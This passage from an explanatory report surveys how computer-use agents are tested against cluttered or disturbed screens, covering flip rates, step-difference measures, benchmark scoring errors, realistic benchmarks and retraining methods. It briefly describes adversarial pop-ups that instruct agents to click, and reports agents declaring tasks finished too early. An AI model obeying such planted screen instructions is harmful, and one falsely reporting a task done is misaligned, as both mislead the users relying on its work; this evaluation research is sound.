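(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to *p* < 0.05. Wang and colleagues use the approximation with a small correction, but use the exact binomial test when fewer than 25 answers changed.

McNemar's test needs one result per task and condition, so for repeated runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved only if every run succeeded. They also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and compares the ranks of the gains and losses. This test counts a drop from two successes in three runs to one, which McNemar's test would ignore.

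In the experiment with cosmetic changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a statistically significant net loss of 20 consistently solved tasks. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5 had a net loss of 1.

### When answers change but the score does not

The flip rate is the share of items whose outcome changes between the two conditions, in either direction. In GUI-Perturbed, restyling a page changed 19 to 21.5% of the models' answers to relational instructions, which describe a target by its position. Yet average accuracy on those instructions changed by at most 1 point. GTA1-7B's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, even though 21.5% of its answers flipped.

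Wang and colleagues combine all the models and types of instruction to compare restyling with zooming out. Each change was tested on 4,680 pairs of answers:

| Change to the page | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |

Both changes made the models' answers unstable, but only zooming out clearly hurt performance. The instability still matters to users because an agent that handled a page correctly may fail on it after a redesign, even if the redesign helps it elsewhere.

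McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but the 4,680 pairs in the combined counts are not independent because the same 390 pages appear in all 12 comparisons. For restyling, the test would give a statistic of 58² / 698, or 4.8, which passes the threshold for significance. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant on its own.

A flip rate also needs a baseline from repeated runs on the clean page, because a model may answer differently when it sees the same page twice. Without it, a tester can't tell how many flips the stressor caused. A low flip rate isn't necessarily good, since an agent that always fails has a flip rate of zero. Such an agent also scores as perfectly consistent on the deviation measure in OpenApps.

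### Detours and extra steps

An agent may complete a task under a stressor but take a much longer route. Wu and colleagues measure this with the Action Difference Rate (ADR), which borrows a method from speech recognition. A GPT-5.5 judge lines up the stressed run with a clean one and counts the substituted steps (*S*), missing steps (*D*) and added steps (*I*). If the clean run has *N* steps,

ADR = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

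Suppose a clean run has four steps: open the search box, type a query, open a result and report the answer. In the stressed run, the agent also closes a banner at the start, and later opens the wrong result and goes back. These three extra steps make the ADR 3/4, or 0.75. The ADR exceeds 1 if the agent adds more steps than the clean run has.

The frameworks' average ADR ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Self-Operating Computer had the highest ADR and also completed the most tasks under disturbances, perhaps because it kept correcting itself. AppAgent had the lowest ADR and completed the fewest. Wu and colleagues note that an agent that gives up early can produce a short run that looks deceptively similar to the clean one. A lower ADR therefore isn't always better, since ADR describes the route an agent takes.

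When both runs succeeded, the average ADR was still 0.81. Some of this apparently large effect may be ordinary variation, since an agent may also take different routes in two clean runs. Wu and colleagues checked the calculation by inserting, deleting and replacing steps in recorded runs. This check shows that the judge can count differences, but it does not show what causes them. Their main results do not compare clean runs with each other.

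The mildest disturbances can serve as a rough substitute for a clean baseline. Among successful pairs, the average ADR was only 0.24 for a shadow behind the text, compared with 1.60 for a pop-up with a very small close button. If ordinary variation alone produced an ADR of 0.81, the value for text shadows would probably be higher. But each disturbance appears in only a few tasks, so a clean baseline would be much better evidence.

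A simpler measure is the number of extra steps, which Liu and colleagues calculate by subtracting the average in the clean condition from the average in the stressed condition. This figure can mislead if it includes failed runs, because an agent that quits early lowers the average and one that loops until the step limit raises it. Counting only the tasks that succeed in both conditions avoids this problem, but it leaves out the tasks on which the stressor did the most damage. Evaluators should state which runs the average includes.

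*ComponentBench* gives one useful baseline for steps. Successful agent runs took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as the human median, depending on the agent, while the corresponding comparison between people gave a ratio of 1.05.

### Errors in the scoring

The measured drop in performance also depends on whether the success check is correct. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts to be wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had completed the task but the check rejected its solution, and in the other seven the task was broken.

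| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct solutions rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

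The samples are too small to rank individual benchmarks, and the runs were hard to judge. Two models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the four reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found eight wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

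Dong and colleagues did not examine runs marked as successes, so their figures can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks agents' work by exploring the computer's resulting state, provides more evidence of strict scoring. It passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official check had failed, and in about 18 of them the official check was wrong. But *Veritas* (2026) found that checks in a different group of agent benchmarks were more often too lenient. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one part removed.

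The effect on a robustness figure depends on whether the errors are equally common in both conditions. Suppose the check rejects a share *f* of correct solutions and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones. If both shares stay the same under the stressor,

measured drop = true drop × (1 − *f* − *g*)

With *f* at 10% and *g* at 5%, a true fall from 80% to 60% appears as a fall from 73% to 56%, which is 17 points instead of 20. This modest error makes the agent look more robust than it is.

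A stressor can also change the check's error rate. If a pop-up leads agents to save files by an unusual route, the check may reject more of their correct solutions. Suppose it rejects 5% of them in the clean condition and 15% in the stressed one. The measured success rate of an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time in both conditions will then fall from 76% to 68%, entirely because of the check.

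Testers with little time should first review the tasks whose outcome changed, because these alone determine the size of the drop. They should review gains as well as losses, because correcting only the wrongly recorded losses would make the agent look too robust.

Reading these runs also shows why agents failed. Of the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues judged genuine, 29.5% came mainly from the agent repeating an action that had no effect, while only 13.9% came from execution and grounding errors. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a screen that never changed. Software can detect many such loops by checking for repeated actions with identical screenshots, although a slow page can produce the same pattern.

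### What a report should state

- The model, framework, type of observation, instructions, temperature and step limit.
- The tasks, how the tester chose them, and how many were left out of each condition and why.
- Each stressor's content, timing and duration, and whether people can still complete the tasks.
- The number of runs per task in each condition, and whether the score is single-run success, pass@k or pass^k.
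- The clean and stressed scores for each stressor, with the number of tasks, both drops and an interval. Any average should exclude the clean condition.
- How many tasks the agent lost and gained, and how many changed between two sets of clean runs.
- How the success check works, and how often a reviewer found it wrong in each condition.
- Any unsafe actions, even in runs that succeeded.

Publishing the result of every run, with screenshots, allows others to recalculate the figures and check the verdicts.

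## Comparing results from clean and realistic environments

Another way to report a robustness gap is to compare an agent's score on a tidy benchmark with its score in an environment built to resemble real use. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completes about 83% of the tasks in the first OSWorld but 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0, which came out in June 2026. These scores don't show how much of the difference comes from messier screens, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and also differ in length, difficulty, scoring and software.

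### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, presents a benchmark of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the tasks in the first OSWorld. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules, collects receipts from email, compares them with bank charges and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by a second model given only a fixed set of facts.

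The desktop looks already in use, with the files, messages and account records of an invented person. Names, dates and amounts agree across programs. The lab also hosts 31 websites, including a bank and a team chat, so that it can control their content.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The completion rate counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not complete.

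Few of the tasks change while the agent is working. XLANG Lab labels ten tasks as dynamic, in which new messages alter the task, and six as streaming, in which the screen keeps moving. In one streaming task, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent's click lands. Even if Opus 4.8 had failed all 16 tasks purely because of these changes, they would account for at most 15 points of the 63-point gap between its two scores. The new messages also change the correct outcome, so they are not strictly stressors.

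Newer models score much higher on OSWorld 2.0, but their runs used different settings. The table combines figures from XLANG Lab, Steel.dev and the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark.

| Model | Who ran it | Completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, on Steel.dev | 31.4% | 68.3% | Maximum effort |
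| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, on its own page | 44.3% | 77.7% | Maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 69.2% | Same subset, best of three runs |

The two Snorkel AI results for Opus 5 differ by 13 points in completion rate, possibly because they used different releases of the benchmark. Results are also harder to compare across sites because Epoch AI charts the completion rate, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial score.

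Developers also report speed and cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports simulated times of about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beats Claude Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Speed may help on a busy computer, because an agent that finishes in half the time sees about half as many notifications. But a total score on OSWorld 2.0 does not measure how many failures those notifications would cause.

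### MyPCBench

In OSWorld 2.0, the personal data is specific to each task. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) instead uses one desktop for all 184 tasks, filled with the records of a fictional office manager, Michael Scott. He has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and 402 food-delivery orders, spread over 17 simulated websites where he is already logged in. The records are consistent with one another. For instance, his trip to Philadelphia appears in a booking, bank charges, boarding passes, emails and chat messages.

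The tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. In one, the agent must send Pam $100 after checking that she is among Michael's contacts. In another, it must say what he usually tips on food deliveries. A model judges each run against 3 to 13 criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them to complete the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 55.4% of the tasks and scoring 81.8% with partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.1% and GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%.

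Agents need much of this personal data, so it is hard to treat all of it as clutter. The 402 delivery orders are irrelevant when the agent sends money to Pam, but they contain the answer to the question about tips. The best agent, Opus, also did not always fail when there were many records. It succeeded on nine of the eleven tasks (82%) that required it to infer a habit from many records.

Tasks with more applications were harder. Opus completed 66% of the tasks that involved one application but 36% of those that involved seven or more. The published percentages for the second group are consistent with 22 tasks, of which Opus would have completed eight, Sonnet three and GPT-5.5 one. Tasks with more applications also tend to have more steps and more criteria to meet, so the number of applications may not be what makes them harder.

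Jang and colleagues also sorted the judge's explanations for failed criteria into five groups. In about three quarters of the explanations, the agent declared the task finished too early or skipped an application it needed. Clutter could contribute to either error, for example by hiding a reminder of an unfinished step, but both can also happen on an empty desktop.

### OS-Omni

Changing the operating system can produce a gap as large as the ones people might attribute to a messy desktop. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November on 300 tasks, with 48 each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. People needed an average of 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, compared with 15 steps and 112 seconds for the first OSWorld, but the tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Agents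 saw only screenshots, and a script checked the final state.

| | Linux | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS | Average of all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 77.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 18.8% | 58.6% |

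The average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as each set of 48. If every task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 201 completed tasks to 200.

Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each operating system, and people succeeded about equally often on every system. Yet Opus 5.5 scored 44 points lower on iOS than on Linux. Agents may have had less training on iOS, or the way the test software relays their taps may have lowered the score. The applications also differ between systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the operating system.

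People in the study failed almost a quarter of the tasks, so the gap between an agent's score and 100% overstates how far it falls short of human performance. On Linux, the three leading models scored higher than the human participants.

### What changes along with the desktop

| | First OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 | MyPCBench | OS-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | About 2 minutes for a person | About 1.6 hours for a person | About 46 actions for the best agent | About 3 minutes for a person |
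| Personal data | What the task needs | A consistent profile for the task | One person's records on the whole desktop | Prepared accounts, carts and calendars |
| Success requires | A correct final state | All checkpoints, about 27 on average | All criteria, 6.5 on average | A correct final state |
| Best score in the original paper | 12.2% | 20.6% | 55.4% | 68.5% |
| Best agent | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

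The best scores come from different models, so the last two rows can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The gap between Opus 4.8's scores on the two OSWorld benchmarks involves only one model, but the benchmarks differ in almost everything else in the table.

Scoring has a large effect on completion rates. If an agent had to pass 27 independent checkpoints, it would need to pass each one 99.3% of the time to complete 83% of the tasks. Real checkpoints are far from independent, because one early mistake can cause several to fail, but an agent can still fail a task with 27 checkpoints in many more ways than a task with one.

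Results also depend on the tools an agent is given. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a separate channel for running commands in OSWorld 2.0, whereas most of the official runs relied on clicking and typing. Adding such a channel does not always help; in MyPCBench, it lowered the partial score of the small model Qwen 3.5 9B from 20.2% to 7.0%.

GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but overlapping windows probably didn't cause most of its failures, since XLANG Lab found that it spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. Old files and contradictory messages could still have misled it, because scripts read those too.

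### How much could length explain?

If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, an agent's chance of completing a task is its per-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. Opus 4.7 took about 318 steps per task in OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld.

| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
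| 97% | 40% | 0.006% |

A score of 83% over 30 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 99.4% per step. Over 318 steps, the same reliability would give a success rate of 14%, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it took one action at a time. The greater number of steps could therefore explain the whole gap, even if clutter had no effect.

The close match is partly luck. When Opus 4.8 worked one action at a time, it took only about 190 steps per task. The formula predicts a 31% completion rate for that length, but the model completed 18.5%. If task length is measured in human time instead, the tasks are 48 times as long and the prediction falls to about 0.01%. The formula shows that length can have a very large effect, but it is too crude to use for subtracting that effect from a score.

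The formula fails mainly because agents can recover from errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 3% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.3% of its steps cause lasting damage. Its chance of completing 318 steps is then 38%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Without repairs, it would be almost zero.

Clutter can also do more harm on longer tasks if it makes an agent worse at recovering from mistakes. If a cluttered desktop lowers the share of repaired mistakes from 90% to 80%, the agent's success rate falls from 91% to 83% on a 30-step task, but from 38% to 15% on a 318-step task. Short controlled tests may therefore greatly understate the harm a disturbance does in a long workflow.

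Agents seem to do little to notice and fix their errors, which took up less than 7% of each agent's effort in XLANG Lab's analysis. Some errors also affect many later steps. If an agent misreads a spending limit, it can carry out every later click correctly and still approve the wrong purchases. Agents also take more steps when they are stuck, so human completion time is a better measure of a task's length than the number of steps.

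In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Longer workflows may also be harder in other ways. Agents' average partial scores were below 30% on 44% of the workflows that take people under half an hour. XLANG Lab attributes these low scores to demands such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video. The 44% could be as few as four workflows out of nine, so it is weak evidence about short workflows in general.

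### Lengthening the original tasks

A better test of length keeps the same tasks and changes only how many the agent does in a row. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined tasks from the first OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks and kept the original success checks. They left out combinations in which one task would break the next, such as by deleting a file it needs. Agents had 75 steps per task and received the instructions either all at once or one at a time.

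The best of the four agents completed 31% of the chains. If failures were independent, an agent that completes 80% of single tasks would complete 64% of two-task chains, 51% of three-task chains and 41% of four-task chains. This suggests that chaining itself adds difficulty, but the comparison is rough because the chains use only 189 of the 361 available tasks, and those may be harder than average. Siu and colleagues found that agents given all the instructions at once failed mostly on exact details of the files they produced. Agents given one instruction at a time more often lost track of the session or stopped working on later tasks.

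Chaining tasks also makes the desktop messier, since a later task can start with files and windows left over from earlier ones. A tester could separate the effect of this clutter from that of the added length by having a script complete the earlier tasks correctly and then giving the agent only the last one. Any drop in performance compared with the original starting state would come from the leftover files and windows, because the agent's own task would be the same length.

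### Controlled stressors or a realistic desktop

A controlled stressor is better for a developer who wants to know what to fix. If the success rate falls when a chat window covers the Save button, and nothing else has changed, the window is the cause. Such tests are also easy to repeat many times. But the tester chooses the disturbances and their severity, so the tests can miss problems that nobody thought to include, and they do not show how often an agent would meet each disturbance in real use.

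A realistic environment suits an employer who is deciding whether to hand a job to an agent. It includes combinations that a list of stressors would miss, such as an old invoice that looks like the current one together with a colleague's message that changes the budget. The score is also closer to how often the agent would finish the whole job, which is what the employer needs to know. But it is hard to tell from a low score what to fix.

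Realistic benchmarks also have limits. MyPCBench has a single user, whose data coding agents helped create, and his records are more consistent with one another than most people's. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) instead has many simulated users request the same task in their own words. It cites a comparison with 451 real people in which simulated users were more polite, wordier and more complete in their first requests. An agent that does well with simulated users may still struggle with a short, vague message from a real one.

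XLANG Lab tried to work out why agents failed in realistic runs by reading the runs and labeling each challenge. A challenge is "handled" if the agent reached it and dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or found a way around it. For example, an agent that gives up before a moving pop-up appears isn't counted as failing to handle pop-ups. The labels are more informative than the total score, but they can't show whether a blocked agent would have finished without the challenge, because nobody ran the same task without it.

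### A study that combines the two

The missing comparison is the same long task on an emptied desktop and on a lived-in one. MyPCBench is a good starting point because its software generates every record from one written profile and restores the machine from a snapshot before each task. A study could work as follows:

1. Choose 60 workflows that the agent completes some of the time, using separate trial runs.
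2. For each one, make an emptied copy of the desktop that keeps only the records the task needs. For the question about tips, this means all the delivery orders but not the emails about paper sales. Outdated documents stay if sorting them out is part of the task.
3. Check that the correct answer is the same on both desktops, and keep the model, tools and applications fixed, as in any test of a stressor.
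4. Run each workflow on both desktops, with and without ordinary interruptions such as an unrelated chat message. Tie each interruption to a point in the work, such as the first saved file, so that fast and slow agents meet it at the same stage.
5. Have people do the tasks too, with different people on each desktop so that nobody remembers the answers.

With four attempts in each of the four conditions, the study takes 960 runs. XLANG Lab reports that OSWorld 2.0 costs about $72 per task for Opus 4.8 and $26 for GPT-5.5. At those rates, the study would cost roughly $70,000 with Opus 4.8 or $24,000 with GPT-5.5. The shorter tasks in MyPCBench should cost less.

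If the agent succeeds about half the time, variation between runs alone gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the effect of the lived-in desktop. The margin is about 13 points for the interaction, which is how much more interruptions lower the success rate on a lived-in desktop than on an emptied one. A study of this size could detect a large effect of clutter but could easily miss a moderate interaction. Giving partial credit would probably reduce both margins.

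Evaluators can also test the effect of workflow length by splitting each workflow into parts and starting each part from a correct saved state. If the agent does equally well on the separate parts on the clean and lived-in desktops, but completes fewer whole workflows on the lived-in one, it can read the crowded screens well enough. Its developers should then look at how it keeps track of information and corrects its mistakes.

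## Making agents more robust

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the agent's instructions, but such warnings did little against the pop-up attacks of 2024. The next option is to retrain the model on disturbed screens. Developers who can't do that can change the software around the model, by changing when the agent looks at the screen or by letting it work through channels other than the screen.

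### Reinforcement learning on disturbed screens

Sun and colleagues built AgentHijack-Agent to fix the weaknesses they found in UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It combines further training of that model with a helper called the onlooker.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. The agent attempts each task four times, each time on a separate virtual machine with randomly chosen visual disturbances, such as a pop-up or a subtitle. A completed task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, with a penalty of 1 for output in the wrong format. The software then compares each attempt with the group:

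advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of the four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed one has −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the software replaces one of them with a stored success from earlier in training.

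Random disturbances expose the model to many kinds of screen, but they also add chance to the comparison between attempts. If three attempts fail on screens with a pop-up and a fourth succeeds on a screen with a subtitle, the fourth gets credit even though it may have succeeded because its screen was easier.

The onlooker is the same trained model with different instructions. After each action, it compares the screenshots from before and after and writes one sentence about what changed. The agent reads these sentences along with its earlier screenshots, which should help it notice changes it didn't make. In the Python file task that had derailed the original model, the new agent ignored the menu opened by the stray click and went back to the file dialog. However, the onlooker's instructions ask for the main difference "caused by the action", which could encourage the mistake it is meant to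 prevent. Asking it to describe every change, whatever the cause, would be safer.

Before the first action, the onlooker also checks the screen for a lock or a missing connection and asks the user to fix it.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack-Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | 27.8% | 3.6 points |
| Pop-up | 10.3% | 21.5% | 11.2 points |
| Verification | 10.5% | 20.2% | 9.7 points |
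| Marks | 23.3% | 27.3% | 4.0 points |
| Subtitle | 22.8% | 26.5% | 3.7 points |
| App minimisation | 20.8% | 24.5% | 3.7 points |
| Multiple apps | 19.3% | 21.2% | 1.9 points |
| Accidental touch | 22.5% | 24.4% | 1.8 points |
| Network error | 22.0% | 23.1% | 1.1 points |
| Resolution change | 11.7% | 12.5% | 0.8 points |

The agent improved in every condition, including the clean one, so higher scores under disturbance don't by themselves show that it became more robust. It clearly became more robust to pop-ups, where its relative drop in score fell from 58% to 23%. On the locked screen, the gain depends on someone unlocking the machine. Across the other seven disturbances, the average gain was 2.4 points, less than the gain without any disturbance, so the average drop grew from 3.9 points to 5.0.

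Training hardly helped with the resolution change, even though it is one of the visual disturbances. Shrinking a screenshot removes detail that training can't restore, and any error in how the test software converts coordinates would also limit the gain.

The score of 20.2% with locked screens suggests that the onlooker missed many of them. If unlocking the machine restored the full clean score, the onlooker caught only a little over half. Its instructions name only a login screen and a lost connection, the same two starting errors used in the benchmark, and omit other faults such as a full disk or an expired subscription.

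Sun and colleagues also found that success fell when they removed any one of the reinforcement learning, the summaries or the initial check. Larger models did better as onlookers, but the team kept the small one to reduce computation. The whole system also beat the original model with more marks, repeated stray clicks or different pop-up texts, although both did worse as the disturbances became more severe.

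These experiments do not include a comparison with the same reinforcement learning on clean screens. Without it, we cannot tell whether the agent learned anything from the disturbances or only benefited from the training itself.

Training took a lot of computing, with up to 7,680 runs on live machines (four attempts at each of 128 tasks in each of 15 rounds). In use, the onlooker also adds about one model call per step.

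### Searching for successful runs

*ENVS* includes the missing comparison. Zhou and colleagues first search for runs that succeed and only then train the model to imitate them.

At each step of the search, the untrained model proposes 32 next actions. Software groups nearly identical actions, such as clicks close together, and keeps at most the three largest groups. Suppose a chat window covers the Save button. If 18 proposals are to click where the button was, 9 to press Ctrl+S, 4 to close the chat window and 1 to scroll, the software drops the scroll. The current machine performs the click. Two new machines repeat the earlier steps, then one presses Ctrl+S and the other closes the chat window. When the runs end, the software keeps only those that pass OSWorld's success check.

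Every step of a successful run becomes a training example, in which the model sees the instruction and the screens so far and learns to produce the action that was taken. Easy tasks and long runs would dominate such a collection. To prevent this, each step gets the weight

(1 − *s*)^β / *T*

where *s* is the task's success rate during the search, *T* is its number of saved steps, and β controls how strongly training favours hard tasks. With β = 1, a task with a success rate of 80% has a total weight of 0.2, however many steps it contributes, and one with a success rate of 20% has a total weight of 0.8. A cap limits the weight of very rare successes.

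In the noisy version, some branches of the search also included interruptions, so the successful runs include examples of closing a dialog or returning to the right window. The researchers compared both versions with ARPO, a reinforcement learning method like the one Sun and colleagues adapted. All agents started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The scores are pass@8 on 300 tasks, with the number of solved tasks in brackets.

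| Training | Clean test | OSWorld-Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% (68) | 20.3% (61) |
| Search, clean runs | 30.3% (91) | 28.3% (85) |
| Search, noisy runs | 29.0% (87) | 29.0% (87) |
| Reinforcement learning, clean | 26.7% (80) | 23.7% (71) |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy | 22.3% (67) | 21.7% (65) |

Training on clean runs raised the score on the noisy test by 24 tasks. Training on noisy runs instead added two more, a difference that chance could easily account for. The agent trained on noisy runs did no worse on the noisy test than on the clean one, but only because it solved four fewer clean tasks and two more noisy ones than the agent trained on clean runs. This evidence gives little reason to prefer it.

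Reinforcement learning with noise did worse than reinforcement learning without it, even on the noisy test. One likely reason is that a group of attempts teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success and the group has *G* attempts, the chance of a useful group is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

With the eight attempts used in these experiments, reducing *p* from 20% to 10% lowers the share of useful groups from 83% to 57%. The training noise was also harsher than the test noise. Tasks that the agent solved at least half the time received three to five interruptions within 15 steps, while each test task had one interruption.

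The search took 138 GPU-hours for clean runs and 153 for noisy ones, while reinforcement learning took 184 and 192. The agent trained on clean runs still reached 27.0% on the clean test with only 30% of the collected data.

Some of the advantage may come from measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts. An agent that varies its approach is more likely to do so, even if a typical attempt is no better. On 54 sample screens, the agent trained on clean runs effectively chose among 3.1 different actions, compared with 2.4 for the untrained model and 1.9 for the agent from clean reinforcement learning. Single-run success rates would show how much of the gain a user would notice.

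The model trained on noisy runs also matched or beat the one trained on clean runs in all twelve tests of visual reasoning. The largest difference was in refusing impossible instructions, where the untrained model scored 14.8%, the clean version 1.9% and the noisy version 16.7%. These percentages would fit eight, one and nine correct answers out of 54, so the difference is suggestive but rests on few cases. Refusing matters because an agent that never does it will click on something even when its target isn't there.

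### A fine-tuning trial that failed

In GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues tried a much lighter form of training. They used LoRA to fine-tune UI-TARS-1.5-7B on thousands of altered web pages, each paired with the correct click. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, here equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters.

The team compared restyled pages, pages with smaller text, pages at 70% zoom, and a mixture of all three. They also tried a larger set of altered pages and an equally large set of ordinary examples from five existing collections. The table gives each model's average accuracy on unchanged pages and its drop in accuracy at 70% zoom.

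| Training data | Unchanged pages | Loss from zoom, direct | Loss from zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 6,500 smaller text or zoomed | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 6,500 mixed | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| About 25,000 mixed | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points |
| About 25,000 mixed, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
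| 25,000 ordinary examples | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

None of the training sets made the model noticeably better at handling zoomed pages, even though some included them. Zoom still caused a statistically significant drop in the trained models' accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons. Most of the changes from training were tiny, though Wang and colleagues describe the results as degradation. The clearest harm came from three passes over the large mixed set, which lowered accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions from 85.3% to 77.2% in one setting. A single pass over a set of that size did much less harm, so repetition may matter more than the amount of data.

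Wang and colleagues suspect the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the written coordinates of the correct click, and it doesn't directly reward clicking a different point inside the same button. With so few trainable parameters, the model may also have learned quirks of the altered pages instead of a general skill.

They suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative because GTA1, the model trained that way, did far better on relational instructions. But GTA1 was still sensitive to scale and lost accuracy on zoomed pages. The failed trial of adding varied screenshots tested only one small LoRA setting, so it is a reason to doubt that adding them is enough, but not to doubt that training can ever help.

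### Why the training results differ

All three projects trained the same seven-billion-parameter model, so differences between models can't explain why one reports a large gain, another a small one and the third none.

The size of the original loss probably explains much of the difference in how much training helped. AgentHijack's pop-ups lowered the untrained model's score by 14 points, so training had plenty to recover. The interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy reduced the number of tasks it completed by only seven out of 300, so even training that removed this loss completely would barely change the total.

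The studies also differ in how much their training and test conditions overlap. AgentHijack-Agent was trained on the same kinds of visual disturbance used in its test, so it could have learned that a large box about installing an extension never matters. Its gain persisted when the pop-up was reworded, but every version still included an instruction to click. Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on interruptions held out from training.

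Task overlap is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues took their 128 training tasks from the benchmark and report no separate score for the tasks they left out of training. An agent that has practised a task can remember where to click, which helps whether or not a pop-up is present.

On the noisy test in *ENVS*, the agent trained on noisy runs with the search method solved 76 of the 86 tasks used in training, while the untrained model solved 57. On the other 214 tasks, the agent solved 11 and the untrained model solved four. Noisy reinforcement learning also solved 11 of those 214, so the search method's entire advantage over it on the noisy test came from tasks the agent had practised.

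The 214 tasks are not a fair test of transfer either, because most of them were far too hard for the untrained model. A random split would have put some manageable tasks on each side.

A better experiment would train one copy of a model on clean screens and another on disturbed ones, with the same number of attempts. The researchers would hold out a random third of the tasks and several types of disturbance for testing, and repeat the training a few times because two runs can give different agents. If the copy trained on disturbed screens does better on new tasks with new disturbances, it has learned something general, but if it does better only with a pop-up it saw in training, it has just learned to ignore that pop-up.

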